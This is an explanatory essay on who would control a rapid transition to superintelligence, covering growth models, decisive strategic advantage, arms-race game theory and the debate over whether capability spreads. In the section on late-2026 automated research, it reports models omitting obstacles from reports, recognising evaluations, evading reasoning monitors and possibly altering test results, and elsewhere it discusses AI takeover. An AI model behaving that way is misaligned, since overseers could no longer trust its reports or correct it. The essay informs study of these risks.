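# Who would control a rapid transition to general intelligence, and who would bear its risks

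## What a rapid transition is, and what it means to control one

In a rapid transition, artificial intelligence goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it within months or a few years, too fast for governments, courts and companies to adapt at their usual pace. Nobody has observed one. The idea dates from the 1960s, and it has become a policy question because AI companies now use their own systems for part of the research that produces the next ones. If a rapid transition happened, someone might control the resulting systems, or nobody might. Either way, the consequences would affect people who took no part in building them.

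### The terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that does most cognitive work at least as well as capable humans. Writers differ on how capable it must be. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, compare the system with the most competent humans. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, require performance above the 90th percentile of skilled adults across a wide range of non-physical tasks. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable ...". Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* splits that definition into two requirements, breadth and autonomy.

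A system can meet one of these standards and miss another, as roughly happened in September 2026. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra with the words "Welcome to the AGI era", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Days earlier its chief executive, Sam Altman, had reportedly called AGI "a very poorly defined term", according to Hindustan Times' *GPT-6 Astra*. The model scored 99.9 per cent on ARC-AGI-3, a test that places an AI agent in unfamiliar game-like environments without instructions, but 62.7 per cent under the standard set-up, which removes the model's memory of its own reasoning between moves. ARC Prize, which runs the test, said that the result does not prove AGI, because the environments are closed and rule-bound, unlike the world.

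Superintelligence is an AI system far better than the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Rendall and colleagues suggest that the gap might be as great as the one between humans and fieldmice. In an intelligence explosion, progress accelerates because AI systems do the research that improves AI systems. This is the main reason people give for expecting superintelligence to come soon after AGI.

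### From Good to Bostrom

The British mathematician I. J. Good made the original argument for a rapid transition in 1965. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any human, however clever. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than humans can, those machines could design better ones still, and "the intelligence of man would be left far behind". The argument also requires each round to yield enough improvement, soon enough, to keep the next round going. Good left this premise implicit, and most of the later dispute concerns it.

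Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, credits David Chalmers with the first comprehensive philosophical analysis of an intelligence explosion, which came only in 2010. Hutter also distinguishes an explosion of speed from an explosion of intelligence. Running the same mind a thousand times faster gives more thought per day, but not necessarily better thought.

Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) brought the subject to a wide readership and supplied terms for how long a transition takes. Bostrom measures the transition from when a system reaches human level to when it becomes superintelligent. He treats the rate of improvement as the effort and skill that go into improving the system, divided by the system's resistance to improvement. A slow transition takes decades or centuries, long enough to try out policies in turn and build new institutions. A moderate one takes months or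 years, so governments could apply the laws and agencies they already have, but would struggle to design new ones or to solve hard coordination problems. A fast transition takes minutes, hours or days and leaves almost no room for deliberate human action, so the outcome depends on preparations already in place. A rapid transition as defined above falls in Bostrom's moderate band.

To show why even that pace is hard, MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the events of 1925 to 2025 squeezed into ten years. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev. The faster pace is a problem only because human thought, committee schedules and elections do not speed up with technology. MacAskill and Moorhouse also compare it to a century of ordinary length in which everyone is awake for an hour and forty minutes a day. They think AI will probably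 drive a hundred years of technological development in under a decade. Their argument requires AI that can stand in for human researchers and that grows in quantity far faster than the human research workforce, but it does not require superintelligence.

### Control over the system, and control over other people

"Control" has two meanings in this debate, and writers conflate them. One is humans' ability to correct, restrain or shut down an AI system. Loss of control means that humans can no longer do this with the systems that shape events. The other is the control that people with such a system have over people without one. MacAskill and Moorhouse list AI takeover and human takeover as separate dangers, with human takeover coming from whoever controls superintelligence.

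A government or company can use an AI system to dominate others only if the system does what its operators want. Technical success at controlling AI therefore removes the danger of a system escaping human control, but makes this kind of domination possible. Rendall and colleagues describe the contrast in terms of international relations: a state with a decisive advantage could replace the present anarchy among states with a hierarchy, but a superintelligence that escaped human control might itself be at the top.

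*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) sorts published expert opinion into three camps, two of which disagree about whether operators could keep a superintelligent system under their control. Adherents of the dominance doctrine think they could, and expect the first actor with sufficiently advanced AI to gain overwhelming power over all others. Adherents of the extinction doctrine agree about the speed and extent of progress, but expect humanity to lose control of superintelligence, with extinction or permanent disempowerment as the likely result. Adherents of the replacement doctrine reject the premise that the other two share. They expect AI to take over much human work, and think it may concentrate wealth and spread manipulation, but they don't expect it to let one actor prevail over all others or to end human civilisation. The paper acknowledges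 that the boundaries between the doctrines are not sharp and that many experts hedge between them.

Control over a system also comes in degrees. HK01's *ChatGPT面世4周年 OpenAI拋出震撼底線* reports that Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, argued in an essay of 1 December 2026 that even a fully aligned AI, one that reliably pursues what people want, could pass beyond human control if it far exceeded human understanding. People who cannot follow what a system does may be able to shut it off but have no good grounds for doing so.

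### Exposure, payment and consent

To say that someone "bears the risk" of AI can mean that the harm may reach them, that they would pay for it afterwards, or that they accepted it beforehand. A mountaineer who buys rescue insurance bears risk in all three senses, but in AI development these roles fall to different parties. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) notes that OpenAI and Anthropic have reported security incidents in which test versions of their models reached third-party platforms online. In such a case, the developer decided to run the test, the harm falls on the platform's owners and users, and who pays for the repairs depends on contracts, insurance and courts.

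Economists call a harm an external cost when it falls on people other than those who chose the action that caused it. Compensation can move the cost back to the chooser afterwards, but only if the victims survive, can identify the source and face a defendant with enough money. Compensation also doesn't give victims a say in the decision, so a person could be paid in full for a harm she would have voted to avoid. People who do get a vote may still go uncompensated if the risk they voted for ruins them.

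### Would an explosion happen?

The most careful recent treatment of the mathematics is by the philosopher Toby Ord. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, begins with the equation that most modellers use. Let $A$ stand for the capability of AI systems and $\dot{A}$ for the rate at which it rises:

$$\dot{A} = kA^r$$

Capability grows exponentially if $r = 1$ and more slowly than that if $r < 1$. If $r > 1$, the curve approaches infinity at a finite date, which mathematicians call a singularity. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects a real system to reach infinity. The claim is that growth might follow this curve for a while, possibly across a very large range of capability, before it hits some limit.

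The value of $r$ comes from a model of innovation that economists use for whole economies:

$$\dot{A} = \delta L^{\lambda} A^{1-\beta}$$

Here $L$ is the number of researchers and $\delta$ their productivity. The exponent $\lambda$, at most 1, reflects the duplication that sets in when many people work at once, and $\beta$ reflects the tendency of ideas to get harder to find. With a fixed human workforce, growth falls short of exponential. Now let AI systems do the research, and let $A$ measure how efficiently they use computing capacity $C$. The workforce becomes $L = CA$, and with $C$ held constant the exponent on $A$ becomes $1 + \lambda - \beta$. Growth is explosive if $\lambda$ exceeds $\beta$, in other words if the extra researchers contribute more than the rising difficulty of research takes away. (What explodes in this version is efficiency, and so the quantity of AI labour, which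 is a more modest thing than Good had in mind.)

David Thorstad's "Against the singularity hypothesis" (2025), which Rendall and colleagues count among what may be the strongest sceptical pieces, disputes the growth assumptions. One objection is that good ideas get harder to find and fields have needed ever more researchers to keep up a steady pace, which amounts to saying that $\beta$ is large. Another is that the slowest input limits overall progress, so abundant thinking would not speed up work that waits on chips, energy or long experiments. Thorstad also points out that exponential growth in hardware has often produced only linear gains in what computers can do.

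That last objection is weaker than it looks, because it depends on how progress is measured. Ord gives the example of chess programs, whose progress is roughly linear in Elo points, the standard rating. Elo is the logarithm of a more basic measure of playing strength, and on that measure the same programs have improved exponentially. The objections about harder ideas and slow inputs are stronger, and Ord's analysis gives some support to the one about slow inputs.

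Ord's central point is that a feedback loop takes time, because an AI system has to design, train and test its successor before the successor can contribute anything. He calls the length of one trip round the loop the generation time, and proves that capability reaches a singularity if and only if the sum of all the generation times is finite while the sum of all the improvements is infinite. In an old model by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, AI systems working as researchers double the speed of computers in two years. They then think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the next six months, and infinitely many doublings fit into four years. But if a trip can never take less than some minimum time, say a few weeks for a training run, only finitely many trips fit into any finite period and there is no singularity, however large each improvement is. Ord thinks such a minimum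 is very likely.

He instead expects growth in phases. Human researchers set the first exponential rate. Automation then shortens the loop, and the growth rate climbs until the loop reaches its minimum length and growth settles at a much faster exponential rate. Finally, the curve flattens at a ceiling, which could be the limit of a particular design or of the training data and need not be anywhere near the limits of intelligence itself.

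Arguments against a singularity therefore don't rule out a rapid transition. A few years on the steep part of Ord's curve would be enough. During those years, any lead, meaning the time by which one developer or country is ahead of the next, would also produce a larger gap in capability. If capability on some measure doubles every year, a developer six months ahead has a system about 1.4 times as capable as the runner-up's. If it doubles every month, the same lead makes the system 64 times as capable.

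The evidence does not show whether the steep part will come. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI experts, cited by Rendall and colleagues, more than half of the participants gave at least even odds that technological progress would run over ten times faster in the five years after AI outperformed humans at most tasks. Their answers are informed opinions about something none of them has seen. Ord warns that returns over a finite period cannot show whether a process will explode, and he suggests that governments might require leading developers to report their generation times. These reports would at least show whether the loop is getting shorter.

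### Where automated research stood in late 2026

OpenAI's releases that autumn are one public marker. Axios reported that OpenAI described GPT-6 Astra as its first model to have other models play a significant role in supervising its training. In late September OpenAI said it had held back a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, which fell short at staying within the scope users had authorised. Bloomberg reported that the company also briefly paused training of its most capable systems and resumed after cutting off the models' internet access.

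GPT-6.2 Astra followed on 17 November. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published the same day, rated it "High" for AI self-improvement under the Preparedness Framework, which the company uses to grade its models' risks. No model OpenAI had previously released to the public met that threshold, and the lighter GPT-6.2 Sol does not either. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) describes the category as the capacity to help improve AI systems.

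Five tests inform the rating. The model has to diagnose failed OpenAI experiments from their code and logs, write a faster routine for an OpenAI chip, cut the time needed to train a small language model, improve an already trained model on a fixed budget, and build prediction models from competition data. The AI blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, called the gain on the small-model training test a huge jump, but thought the five tests adequate only when combined with the company's internal experience of the model. Because the tests cover individual tasks, a model could pass all five while the research programme around it still waited on computing capacity or human decisions. The rating is therefore evidence that AI systems can do more of the work, but little evidence of how much faster the research now moves.

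The same system card is less reassuring about human control. GPT-6.2 Astra omitted known obstacles from its reports more often than GPT-6 Astra did, showed more signs of recognising when it was being evaluated, and in some tests was better at evading monitors that read its written reasoning. OpenAI says that a model doing research might alter test results or give a misleading account of an experiment, and that if the error survived review, the safety measures for later models would rest on it. Ord raises the same worry on theoretical grounds, that one misaligned system in the chain could corrupt all its successors. OpenAI built a central system, Control Room, which monitors the models' tasks and can halt them. The essay of 1 December went further and proposed a limit on how far superintelligence may exceed humans, which would rise as safeguards improve and people become more capable. HK01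 noted that it remained open who would set the limit and who would check that developers respected it.

### Four views

People who take a rapid transition seriously give four broad answers to the question of who would control it. Some hold that the first developer or state to reach superintelligence would gain what Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage and dominate everyone else. Others expect the capability to spread through publication, imitation, theft or falling cost before any one holder could exploit it alone. A third view is that nobody would be in control, because humans would lose the ability to correct or stop the systems. The fourth answer, more a proposal than a forecast, is that control should be held in common because everyone is exposed to the outcome.

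## The view that the first to arrive would dominate

The view that whoever reaches superintelligence first would rule everyone else owes most to one chapter of Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. In it, Bostrom asks whether one project could gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead in technology and other resources large enough for complete world domination. His answer depends on how fast the transition happens. If it takes hours, days or weeks, the first project will almost certainly finish before a second one starts. If it takes decades, several projects could go through it at the same time, and none would be far enough ahead to dominate. If it takes months or a few years, Bostrom thinks either outcome is possible.

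Later writers who hold the view are less guarded. Amadori and colleagues reconstruct these writers' reasoning as follows. An intelligence explosion begins, and the supply of human experts no longer limits AI research. A lead of a few months, which used to mean a somewhat better model, now means a far more capable one. The leader uses its superior systems to develop weapons, cyber operations and industrial capacity that no rival can withstand, and can then shut down every other AI programme by force or threat. This reasoning depends on the leader keeping control of its own systems.

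### From a lead in months to a gap in capability

The step from months to ability is arithmetic. Suppose capability doubles every $T$ months and the leader is $L$ months ahead. The follower stands where the leader stood $L$ months ago, and the leader has doubled its capability $L/T$ times since then:

$$\frac{A_{\text{leader}}}{A_{\text{follower}}} = 2^{L/T}$$

| Lead | Doubling every 12 months | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every month |
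|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 1.12 | 1.41 | 4 |
| 4 months | 1.26 | 2 | 16 |
| 24 months | 4 | 64 | about 17 million |

In the reasoning that Amadori and colleagues describe, any gap between competitors can only grow once AI does the research. This is true of the absolute difference, but the ratio between the leader and a follower grows only while the doubling time is still shrinking. If the doubling time is constant, the ratio stays the same.

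Bostrom gives a simple model in which it does shrink. Let $I$ be the system's capability and $c$ the constant effort that people put into improving it. Bostrom supposes that improvement gets easier in proportion to $I$. Before the system contributes much, capability doubles every 18 months. At what he calls the crossover point, the system contributes as much as all the people do, and from there

$$\frac{dI}{dt} = (c + I)\,I$$

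The next doubling takes 7.5 months, and the curve reaches infinity 18 months after the crossover. (Bostrom means this as an illustration and expects physical limits to intervene.) If a second project follows the same curve and stays four months behind, the first project is about 1.2 times as capable as the second when it reaches the crossover, 1.8 times as capable a year later, and 5.4 times as capable five months after that.

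Ord expects the feedback loop to reach a minimum length, after which growth would be steadily exponential. The ratio of the leader's capability to a follower's would then stop rising. If capability doubled every month, a leader four months ahead would remain sixteen times as capable as the follower.

Even a modest lead can matter if the fast part of the transition comes late. In Bostrom's example, a project takes nine months to get from human level to the crossover and three more to reach strong superintelligence, with a rival six months behind. The leader becomes superintelligent three months before the rival reaches the crossover. Bostrom says that this would give the leader a decisive advantage and the opportunity to disable its competitors. But the rival would become superintelligent six months after the leader, so whether the lead is decisive also depends on what a new superintelligence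 could accomplish in that time.

The formula holds only if nothing leaks. A follower that steals the leader's trained model closes the gap at once, and one that learns the leader's methods closes part of it. Bostrom notes that Cold War laggards often benefited from espionage and published information, and that seeing that something can be done encourages others to try. He also gives reasons why leaks might become rarer. A follower too far behind may not understand what it copies, an AI system has no disgruntled employees for a competitor to hire, and a strong leader could guard its secrets better or sabotage its rivals.

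The formula also puts both projects on the same growth path, one later than the other. The gap widens faster than the formula predicts if the leader has more computing capacity, and narrows if the follower can skip the leader's failed experiments.

The unit is also a problem, because nobody knows what it would mean for one system to be 17 million times as capable as another. The ratio makes most sense when $A$ measures efficiency, as in Ord's analysis. A factor of sixteen then means that the leader can run sixteen times as much AI labour on the same chips. Sixteen times the labour yields less than sixteen times the research, because researchers duplicate each other's work. It also does not make any single system sixteen times as capable.

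To estimate how large a lead might be, Bostrom looks at six technologies over which the United States and the Soviet Union competed. The runner-up was behind by roughly 49 months on the fission bomb, 36 on the fusion bomb, 4 on satellite launch, 1 on human spaceflight, 4 on the intercontinental missile and 60 on the missile with several independently aimed warheads. Most of these were large engineering projects by two states hiding their work from each other, so they are a loose guide to the lags between AI companies, which researchers can measure directly.

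### What the gap would buy

A lead in capability does not by itself give its holder power over anyone. *AI and International Security*, a paper from OpenAI (Pruet, Makanju et al., 2026), distinguishes three ways AI could shift the balance between states: through deterrence and the use of force, through the resources behind national power, and through a government's ability to understand and adapt to its situation.

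In *Situational Awareness* (2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, focuses on force and resources. He imagines billions of automated scientists and engineers working on military technology, and compares the result to the Gulf War of 1991. Iraq had the fourth-largest army in the world and had dug in, but the American-led coalition destroyed it in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner attributes this to a technological lead of 20 to 30 years, and argues that a lead of one to three years on superintelligence could be as decisive.

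Aschenbrenner's conversion rests on his estimate that superintelligence would compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. At a tenfold speed-up, a lead of two or three years would equal the coalition's 20- or 30-year lead in the Gulf War, but a two-month lead would equal only about 20 months of ordinary progress. He also thinks a lead of months could be decisive, but that depends on the faster pace of an intelligence explosion, in which a few months separate roughly human-level systems from substantially superhuman ones. The first superintelligences might then disable older militaries by hacking, before anyone had built new weapons.

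Another weakness of the comparison is that the coalition had already built its weapons and trained with them, whereas a lead in AI is at first a lead in software and designs. Aschenbrenner answers that robots would automate factories too, so the leader could soon produce billions of drones and millions of missile interceptors. He expects the advantage to defeat even nuclear deterrence, which critics dispute. But factories take time to build, however quickly AI produces the designs, so the case for dominance within months is much weaker than the case for dominance within several years.

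Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, puts more weight on strategy. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (Amodei, 2026), he asks the reader to imagine 50 million people, each more capable than any Nobel Prize winner, who work ten times as fast as everyone else and obey one country's military. He thinks they would always outsmart other countries, as humans would outsmart mice in a war. Besides drones and surveillance, he lists a "virtual Bismarck", an AI that would advise its owner on diplomacy and strategy. He argues that other countries would need comparably powerful AI to defend themselves, and worries that the leader could gain a "runaway advantage" because each generation of AI helps to build the next. He says that nothing in the essay is meant to convey certainty or even likelihood.

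The AI researcher Paul Christiano was sceptical of this view early on, in a guest contribution to *Superintelligence 7* (Grace, 2014), part of an online reading group that Katja Grace led on Bostrom's book. He argues that new technologies usually spread because a small group with a better method still does research more slowly than the rest of the world combined, unless the method makes up for the difference in size. The group also normally earns more by selling its technology than by keeping it to itself. He estimates that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need something like a 10,000-fold jump in productivity to outcompete everyone else, which he finds conceivable but unlikely.

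By Christiano's estimate, a billion-dollar project would need a 10,000-fold jump, equivalent to $10 trillion. Aschenbrenner expects computing clusters that cost more than $100 billion, and a project of that size would need only a hundredfold jump to reach $10 trillion. That is about 6.6 doublings, which the leader has to complete within its lead. With a lead of two years, capability must double every 3.6 months. With four months it must double every 18 days, and with two months every nine days. Larger budgets have made Christiano's objection weaker than it was in 2014, but it is still serious when the lead is only a few months.

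One participant replied that a project need not outproduce the world if it can overpower the world's armies or steal what others make. Christiano answered that AI looks better suited to production than to war, and that governments would be more likely to confiscate a dominant firm's assets than to lose their own to it. Others brought up Cortés and Pizarro, who conquered empires with a few hundred men each. Sceptics pointed out that disease and large numbers of local allies accounted for much of their success. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later became known for forecasts of AI progress, thought this supported the analogy, because an AI could also win by advising one human faction against another.

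The arithmetic does not account for who controls the AI systems. Grace notes that they could together outperform all of humanity without giving anyone a decisive advantage, because different companies, governments and individuals might each control some of the copies, as happens with most technologies. To dominate, a single party that acts as a unit would have to hold the capability and keep it from others. Grace also observes that people who reject Bostrom's conclusion often do so because they doubt his premise about speed, for example that one project could overtake the world in less than a month.

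### Why a leader might decline

Bostrom separates having a decisive advantage from using it to set up a singleton. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top, which can prevent any threat to its supremacy and control major features of its domain, such as taxation and territory. A world dictatorship would qualify, but so would a democratic world republic, or even a moral code that everyone enforced on everyone else. The great benefit of a singleton, in his view, is that it could end arms races and solve other problems that separate states cannot. The danger is that nobody outside could correct it. When a single state turns bad, its people can emigrate, its neighbours can overtake it and foreign examples can inspire reform. A bad singleton would face none of these checks, and with good enough surveillance it might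 last for ever.

The United States had a monopoly on nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949, and Bostrom thinks it may have been able to dominate. Bertrand Russell and John von Neumann advocated launching or threatening a first strike on the Soviet Union. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch plan, which would have put nuclear technology under an international agency. Stalin rejected it because the Soviet bloc could be outvoted. The United States never attempted conquest. President Eisenhower objected to a preventive war, saying "There just aren't enough bulldozers to scrape the bodies off the streets," as quoted in Pimpale's *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*.

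Bostrom gives other reasons for restraint besides cost. People seldom stake everything they own on an even chance of doubling it, and a state would not normally risk all its territory for a 10 per cent chance of ten times as much. Leaders may refuse certain acts whatever the payoff, and they know that revolutions rarely turn out as planned. Conspirators also have reason to fear each other. If 60 members of a group of 100 can seize power and exclude the other 40, then 35 of the 60 can later exclude the remaining 25, and 20 of those 35 can do it again. Each of the original hundred may therefore prefer to keep the existing rules.

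Bostrom argues that superintelligence would weaken these restraints. With enough of a lead, a country could disarm all others without killing anyone, or persuade their populations to disarm. Eisenhower's objection would then no longer apply. An AI system acting for itself might have none of these restraints, since it could have unlimited appetites and no factions. Bostrom concludes that a power with superintelligence and a large enough advantage would be more likely than past powers to form a singleton.

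How far this applies to human leaders depends on the size of the gap in capability, which would have to be enormous to allow conquest without casualties. A country whose systems were two or five times as capable as its rival's might win a war but still find its losses unacceptable. Leaders could also still fear their fellow conspirators, unless AI systems let a handful of people act without helpers, which is the danger of a coup.

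It also matters who "the leader" is. Bostrom distinguishes the people who build a system from those who decide what it is for. The Manhattan Project employed about 130,000 people at its peak, but the army controlled it, under a government that answered to American voters, who were about a tenth of the world's adults. He expects governments to nationalise any project they believe is close to superintelligence, if they notice it in time. A company that arrives first might therefore not stay in charge for long.

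### Turning the concept into something testable

"Complete world domination" is too vague to check, and arguments that a lead would bring power often don't explain how. Pimpale tries to fix both problems in the first part of a planned series, defining a decisive advantage as the ability and plausible political will to stop everyone else from developing stronger technology while continuing to develop one's own. Bostrom treats the will to dominate separately, but Pimpale includes it because a weapon that its owner would never use, even in retaliation, gives no decisive advantage. For example, a disease that killed 99 per cent of humanity might be a decisive weapon for a terrorist group but not for a democracy.

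Pimpale then lists a disarming first strike, drone swarms, chemical and biological weapons, capture of industry, manipulation of people, cyberweapons, nanotechnology and methods not yet thought of as means by which someone could gain such an advantage. The series is meant to cover how plausible each one is, how close the technology is to working, which actors could use it, what materials they would need and how opponents could counter it. It is also meant to estimate the breakout time, which is how long someone would need to control the AI to gain the advantage. A rogue employee could gain it if the breakout time were a few hours, but only states could if it were several years.

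Whether a lead is long enough depends on the breakout time, which is how long the leader needs to develop a means of dominating its rivals. In Bostrom's example, the leader has six months before its rival catches up. That is enough time to develop a cyberweapon that takes weeks, but not to build a drone industry that takes three years. Pimpale expects the first usable means to be something already foreseeable, because a leader who feared competitors would take the first opportunity that worked. If so, analysts could estimate many breakout times in advance.

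Under the revised definition, Pimpale counts an enforceable treaty under which a group of countries runs a single joint AI project as a decisive advantage for those countries' leaders. This is consistent with Bostrom's broad idea of a singleton, but it has the drawback of putting a negotiated monopoly in the same category as a conquest, even though most people who worry about a conquest would welcome a negotiated monopoly. Pimpale also thinks that current methods would take months to years to get from human level to strong superintelligence, which makes several simultaneous contenders more likely and a decisive advantage less likely.

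### A settlement from strength

Some people who think the first to arrive would dominate conclude that democracies must get there first. Amodei (2025), in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, argued that well-enforced controls on chip exports would determine whether the world had one leading AI power or two, and that with only one, the United States and its allies might turn a temporary lead into a lasting advantage. In an earlier essay, which Amadori and colleagues quote, he hoped for an "eternal 1991", a world in which democracies permanently have the upper hand. His 2026 essay adds that a coalition of democracies dominant in AI could contain autocracies and limit their abuse of the technology. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* found the same idea of a walled-off alliance in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, which he published in June 2026.

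His company, Anthropic, takes a similar position. Its *Two scenarios for the US and China in 2028* (2026) states that democracies must lead and that they already have a substantial lead in computing capacity. Anthropic has a commercial interest in this argument, because it competes with the Chinese developers whose chip supply these policies would restrict. Amodei also worries about democracies, which he ranks second among his concerns, after the Chinese Communist Party. He ranks AI companies fourth. 404 Media's *Anthropic CEO Says Limiting China's Access to AI Chips Is Existentially Important* objected to the premise that the only choice is between an American and a Chinese AI dystopia.

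Aschenbrenner wants the United States to have a large lead partly for safety. A two-year lead would let it spend six months checking its systems in the middle of an intelligence explosion, which a two-month lead would not. He proposes that, once it is clear the United States will win, it offer China and other adversaries a share of the technology's peaceful benefits and a guarantee against interference if they accept limits on the technology. He expects them to agree because they would have no better option.

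But a rival can follow the same reasoning. If being second means permanent subjection, China has as much reason to race as the United States, and more reason to act before the outcome is settled. Aschenbrenner acknowledges in a note that there will be a big incentive to disable an enemy's computing clusters before it gains a permanent lead. Yet he would offer the deal when an American victory becomes clear, which is when sabotage is most tempting. *Counter-considerations on AI arms races* argues more generally that a plan for American dominance looks good only if other countries do not respond while the United States carries it out.

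The offer would also be hard to believe, because nobody could hold a country with complete military superiority to a promise not to interfere. Bostrom recounts a smaller-scale precedent from Reykjavík in 1986, when President Reagan offered to share the missile defences that the United States was developing. Gorbachev did not believe him, because the Americans were unwilling to share even their technology for milking cows.

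Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that the assumptions used to justify a race to superintelligence are also reasons not to race. If superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage and states put survival first, then a race raises the risk of war between great powers, of losing control of the systems and of undermining liberal democracy at home. They conclude that the contest is a trust dilemma rather than a prisoner's dilemma. Each side would rather hold back if the other does too, and races only because it fears that the other won't, whereas in a prisoner's dilemma it would do better by racing whatever the other did.

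Let $R$ be the value to one side of mutual restraint, $W$ the value of racing while the other holds back, $D$ the value when both race and $S$ the value of holding back while the other races. If $p$ is the probability that the other side holds back, and $R$ is greater than $W$, restraint is the better choice when

$$p > \frac{D-S}{(R-W)+(D-S)}$$

Suppose being left behind is much worse than both sides racing, so that $D-S$ is 9, while mutual restraint is only slightly better than winning, so that $R-W$ is 1. Each side must then be more than 90 per cent sure that the other will hold back before doing so itself. If the two differences are equal, the threshold is 50 per cent. Katzke and Futerman could therefore be right about the kind of game while Aschenbrenner is right that no agreement would hold. He argues that a secret crash programme could win everything within months, which would make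 $D-S$ very large and the required confidence very high. A more decisive short lead gives both sides a stronger reason to hold back together, but it also makes holding back riskier for each.

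## The view that capability would spread to many

Plans to win a race and fears of losing one both assume the winner can keep its lead. Some people instead expect rivals to catch up before the leader has done much with that lead, so that powerful AI ends up in many hands, as electricity and computers did. Some of them also think this wide spread would be safer than a monopoly. That claim needs a separate argument, because a dangerous capability could spread to everyone and leave everyone worse off.

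### Hanson's argument from many small pieces

The economist Robin Hanson argued that capability would spread to many in a long exchange of blog posts with the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky in late 2008, later published as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). Yudkowsky predicted a "fast, local increase in capability". He meant that within weeks or hours a system would become far smarter than anything else around, according to the passage quoted in *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*.

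Hanson objected mostly to the idea that the transition would be "local". He doubted that a single project would capture the resulting growth. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes his view as a gradual transition, like the agricultural and industrial revolutions, in which each new technology gives other inventors something to build on. But he also thought history gave reason to watch for a transition some time in the next century that would last only several years, after which the world economy would grow a hundred or a thousand times faster.

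Hanson asked readers to imagine a company called UberTool, which builds tools for making better tools, keeps the improvements to itself, and emerges only when its costs are low enough to take over most industries. The closest real case he knew of was Douglas Engelbart, who saw in 1962 that people could use computers to build better computer tools. By 1968 his team could demonstrate the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. Despite this head start, Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team dispersed. Hanson thought this happened because tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and the small ones usually come from a large community of builders and users. He doubted that traveling forward in time to see modern software would have helped Engelbart much.

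Yudkowsky answered that Engelbart's feedback loop was too weak. Better tools made his engineers only slightly faster at building the next tools, so the gains did not compound the way they might in an AI that improves its own design.

By the end of the exchange, Hanson thought the dispute depended on how much of AI is architecture (the few design choices that shape a whole system) and how much is content (the many small, separable things the system has learned). If content matters most and developers share standards, the whole AI sector could grow very quickly without any project getting far ahead. To grow that quickly alone, a project would need a long series of deep insights. Twenty insights that each doubled a system's effectiveness would multiply it by about a million, which Hanson considered far too little. He also saw no sign in AI research of insights arriving at such a rate.

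Yudkowsky thought that AI systems would be too different to share content. Two systems that each learned what an apple is would store the idea in effectively different languages, so every project would have to do its own learning. Hanson replied that academics have little reason to make their systems compatible, but commercial developers work hard at it.

Yudkowsky and Hanson were each partly wrong about AI. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor point out in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that one architecture, the transformer, has dominated the field for most of the past decade. This counts against Yudkowsky's claim about incompatible designs. Today's language models learn mostly from raw text, whereas Hanson had called it "pure fantasy" to expect human-level intelligence from raw data and the right architecture. He had supported Cyc, a project whose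 staff entered common-sense facts by hand. He was more accurate in saying that an AI would have to inherit much of what humans already know. Models take in that knowledge from text, and competitors can collect the same text.

Yudkowsky also pointed out that it is easier to argue that AI systems won't outpace each other than that they won't jointly outpace humans. If they jointly outpaced humans, they might easily agree to exclude them. Hanson thought they would refrain because attacking humans would endanger the property rights and similar institutions that the systems relied on to keep peace among themselves. His answer assumes that the systems could not deny humans the protection of these institutions while keeping it for themselves, but Yudkowsky thought they could do this easily.

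### From a better model to power over others

Narayanan and Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, reach a similar conclusion by a different route. They separate the invention of AI methods, such as large language models, from innovation (building products with those methods) and adoption (a person's or firm's decision to use the products). They use "diffusion" to mean the spread of adoption through a society, not the spread of a capability to the leader's rivals. Each stage has its own speed limits, so a sudden advance in methods need not have sudden effects.

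Proponents' main historical example is electricity. For nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central generating station, electric power made little difference to productivity statistics, because factory owners gained little until they redesigned their buildings around production lines and changed how they hired, trained and managed workers. Safety concerns slow adoption further. Epic, a medical software company, sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis that had looked accurate in internal tests. In use, it missed two thirds of cases. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which are a treatment for sepsis. The program AlphaZero learned to play chess better than any human by playing against itself for a few hours. Self-driving cars took more than two decades to improve through a similar process of practice, because a car that is still learning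 can kill people.

If deployment takes ten years, a six-month lead in methods is only a twentieth of that time. Rivals could have an equally good model while the leader was still looking for customers, permits and factories. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore distinguish intelligence from power, which they define as the ability to modify one's environment. Humans today have much the same brains as their distant ancestors but far more power, because of better knowledge and tools. By the same reasoning, Narayanan and Kapoor expect people working with AI to remain about as capable as any AI working alone, except in a few tasks where speed is decisive.

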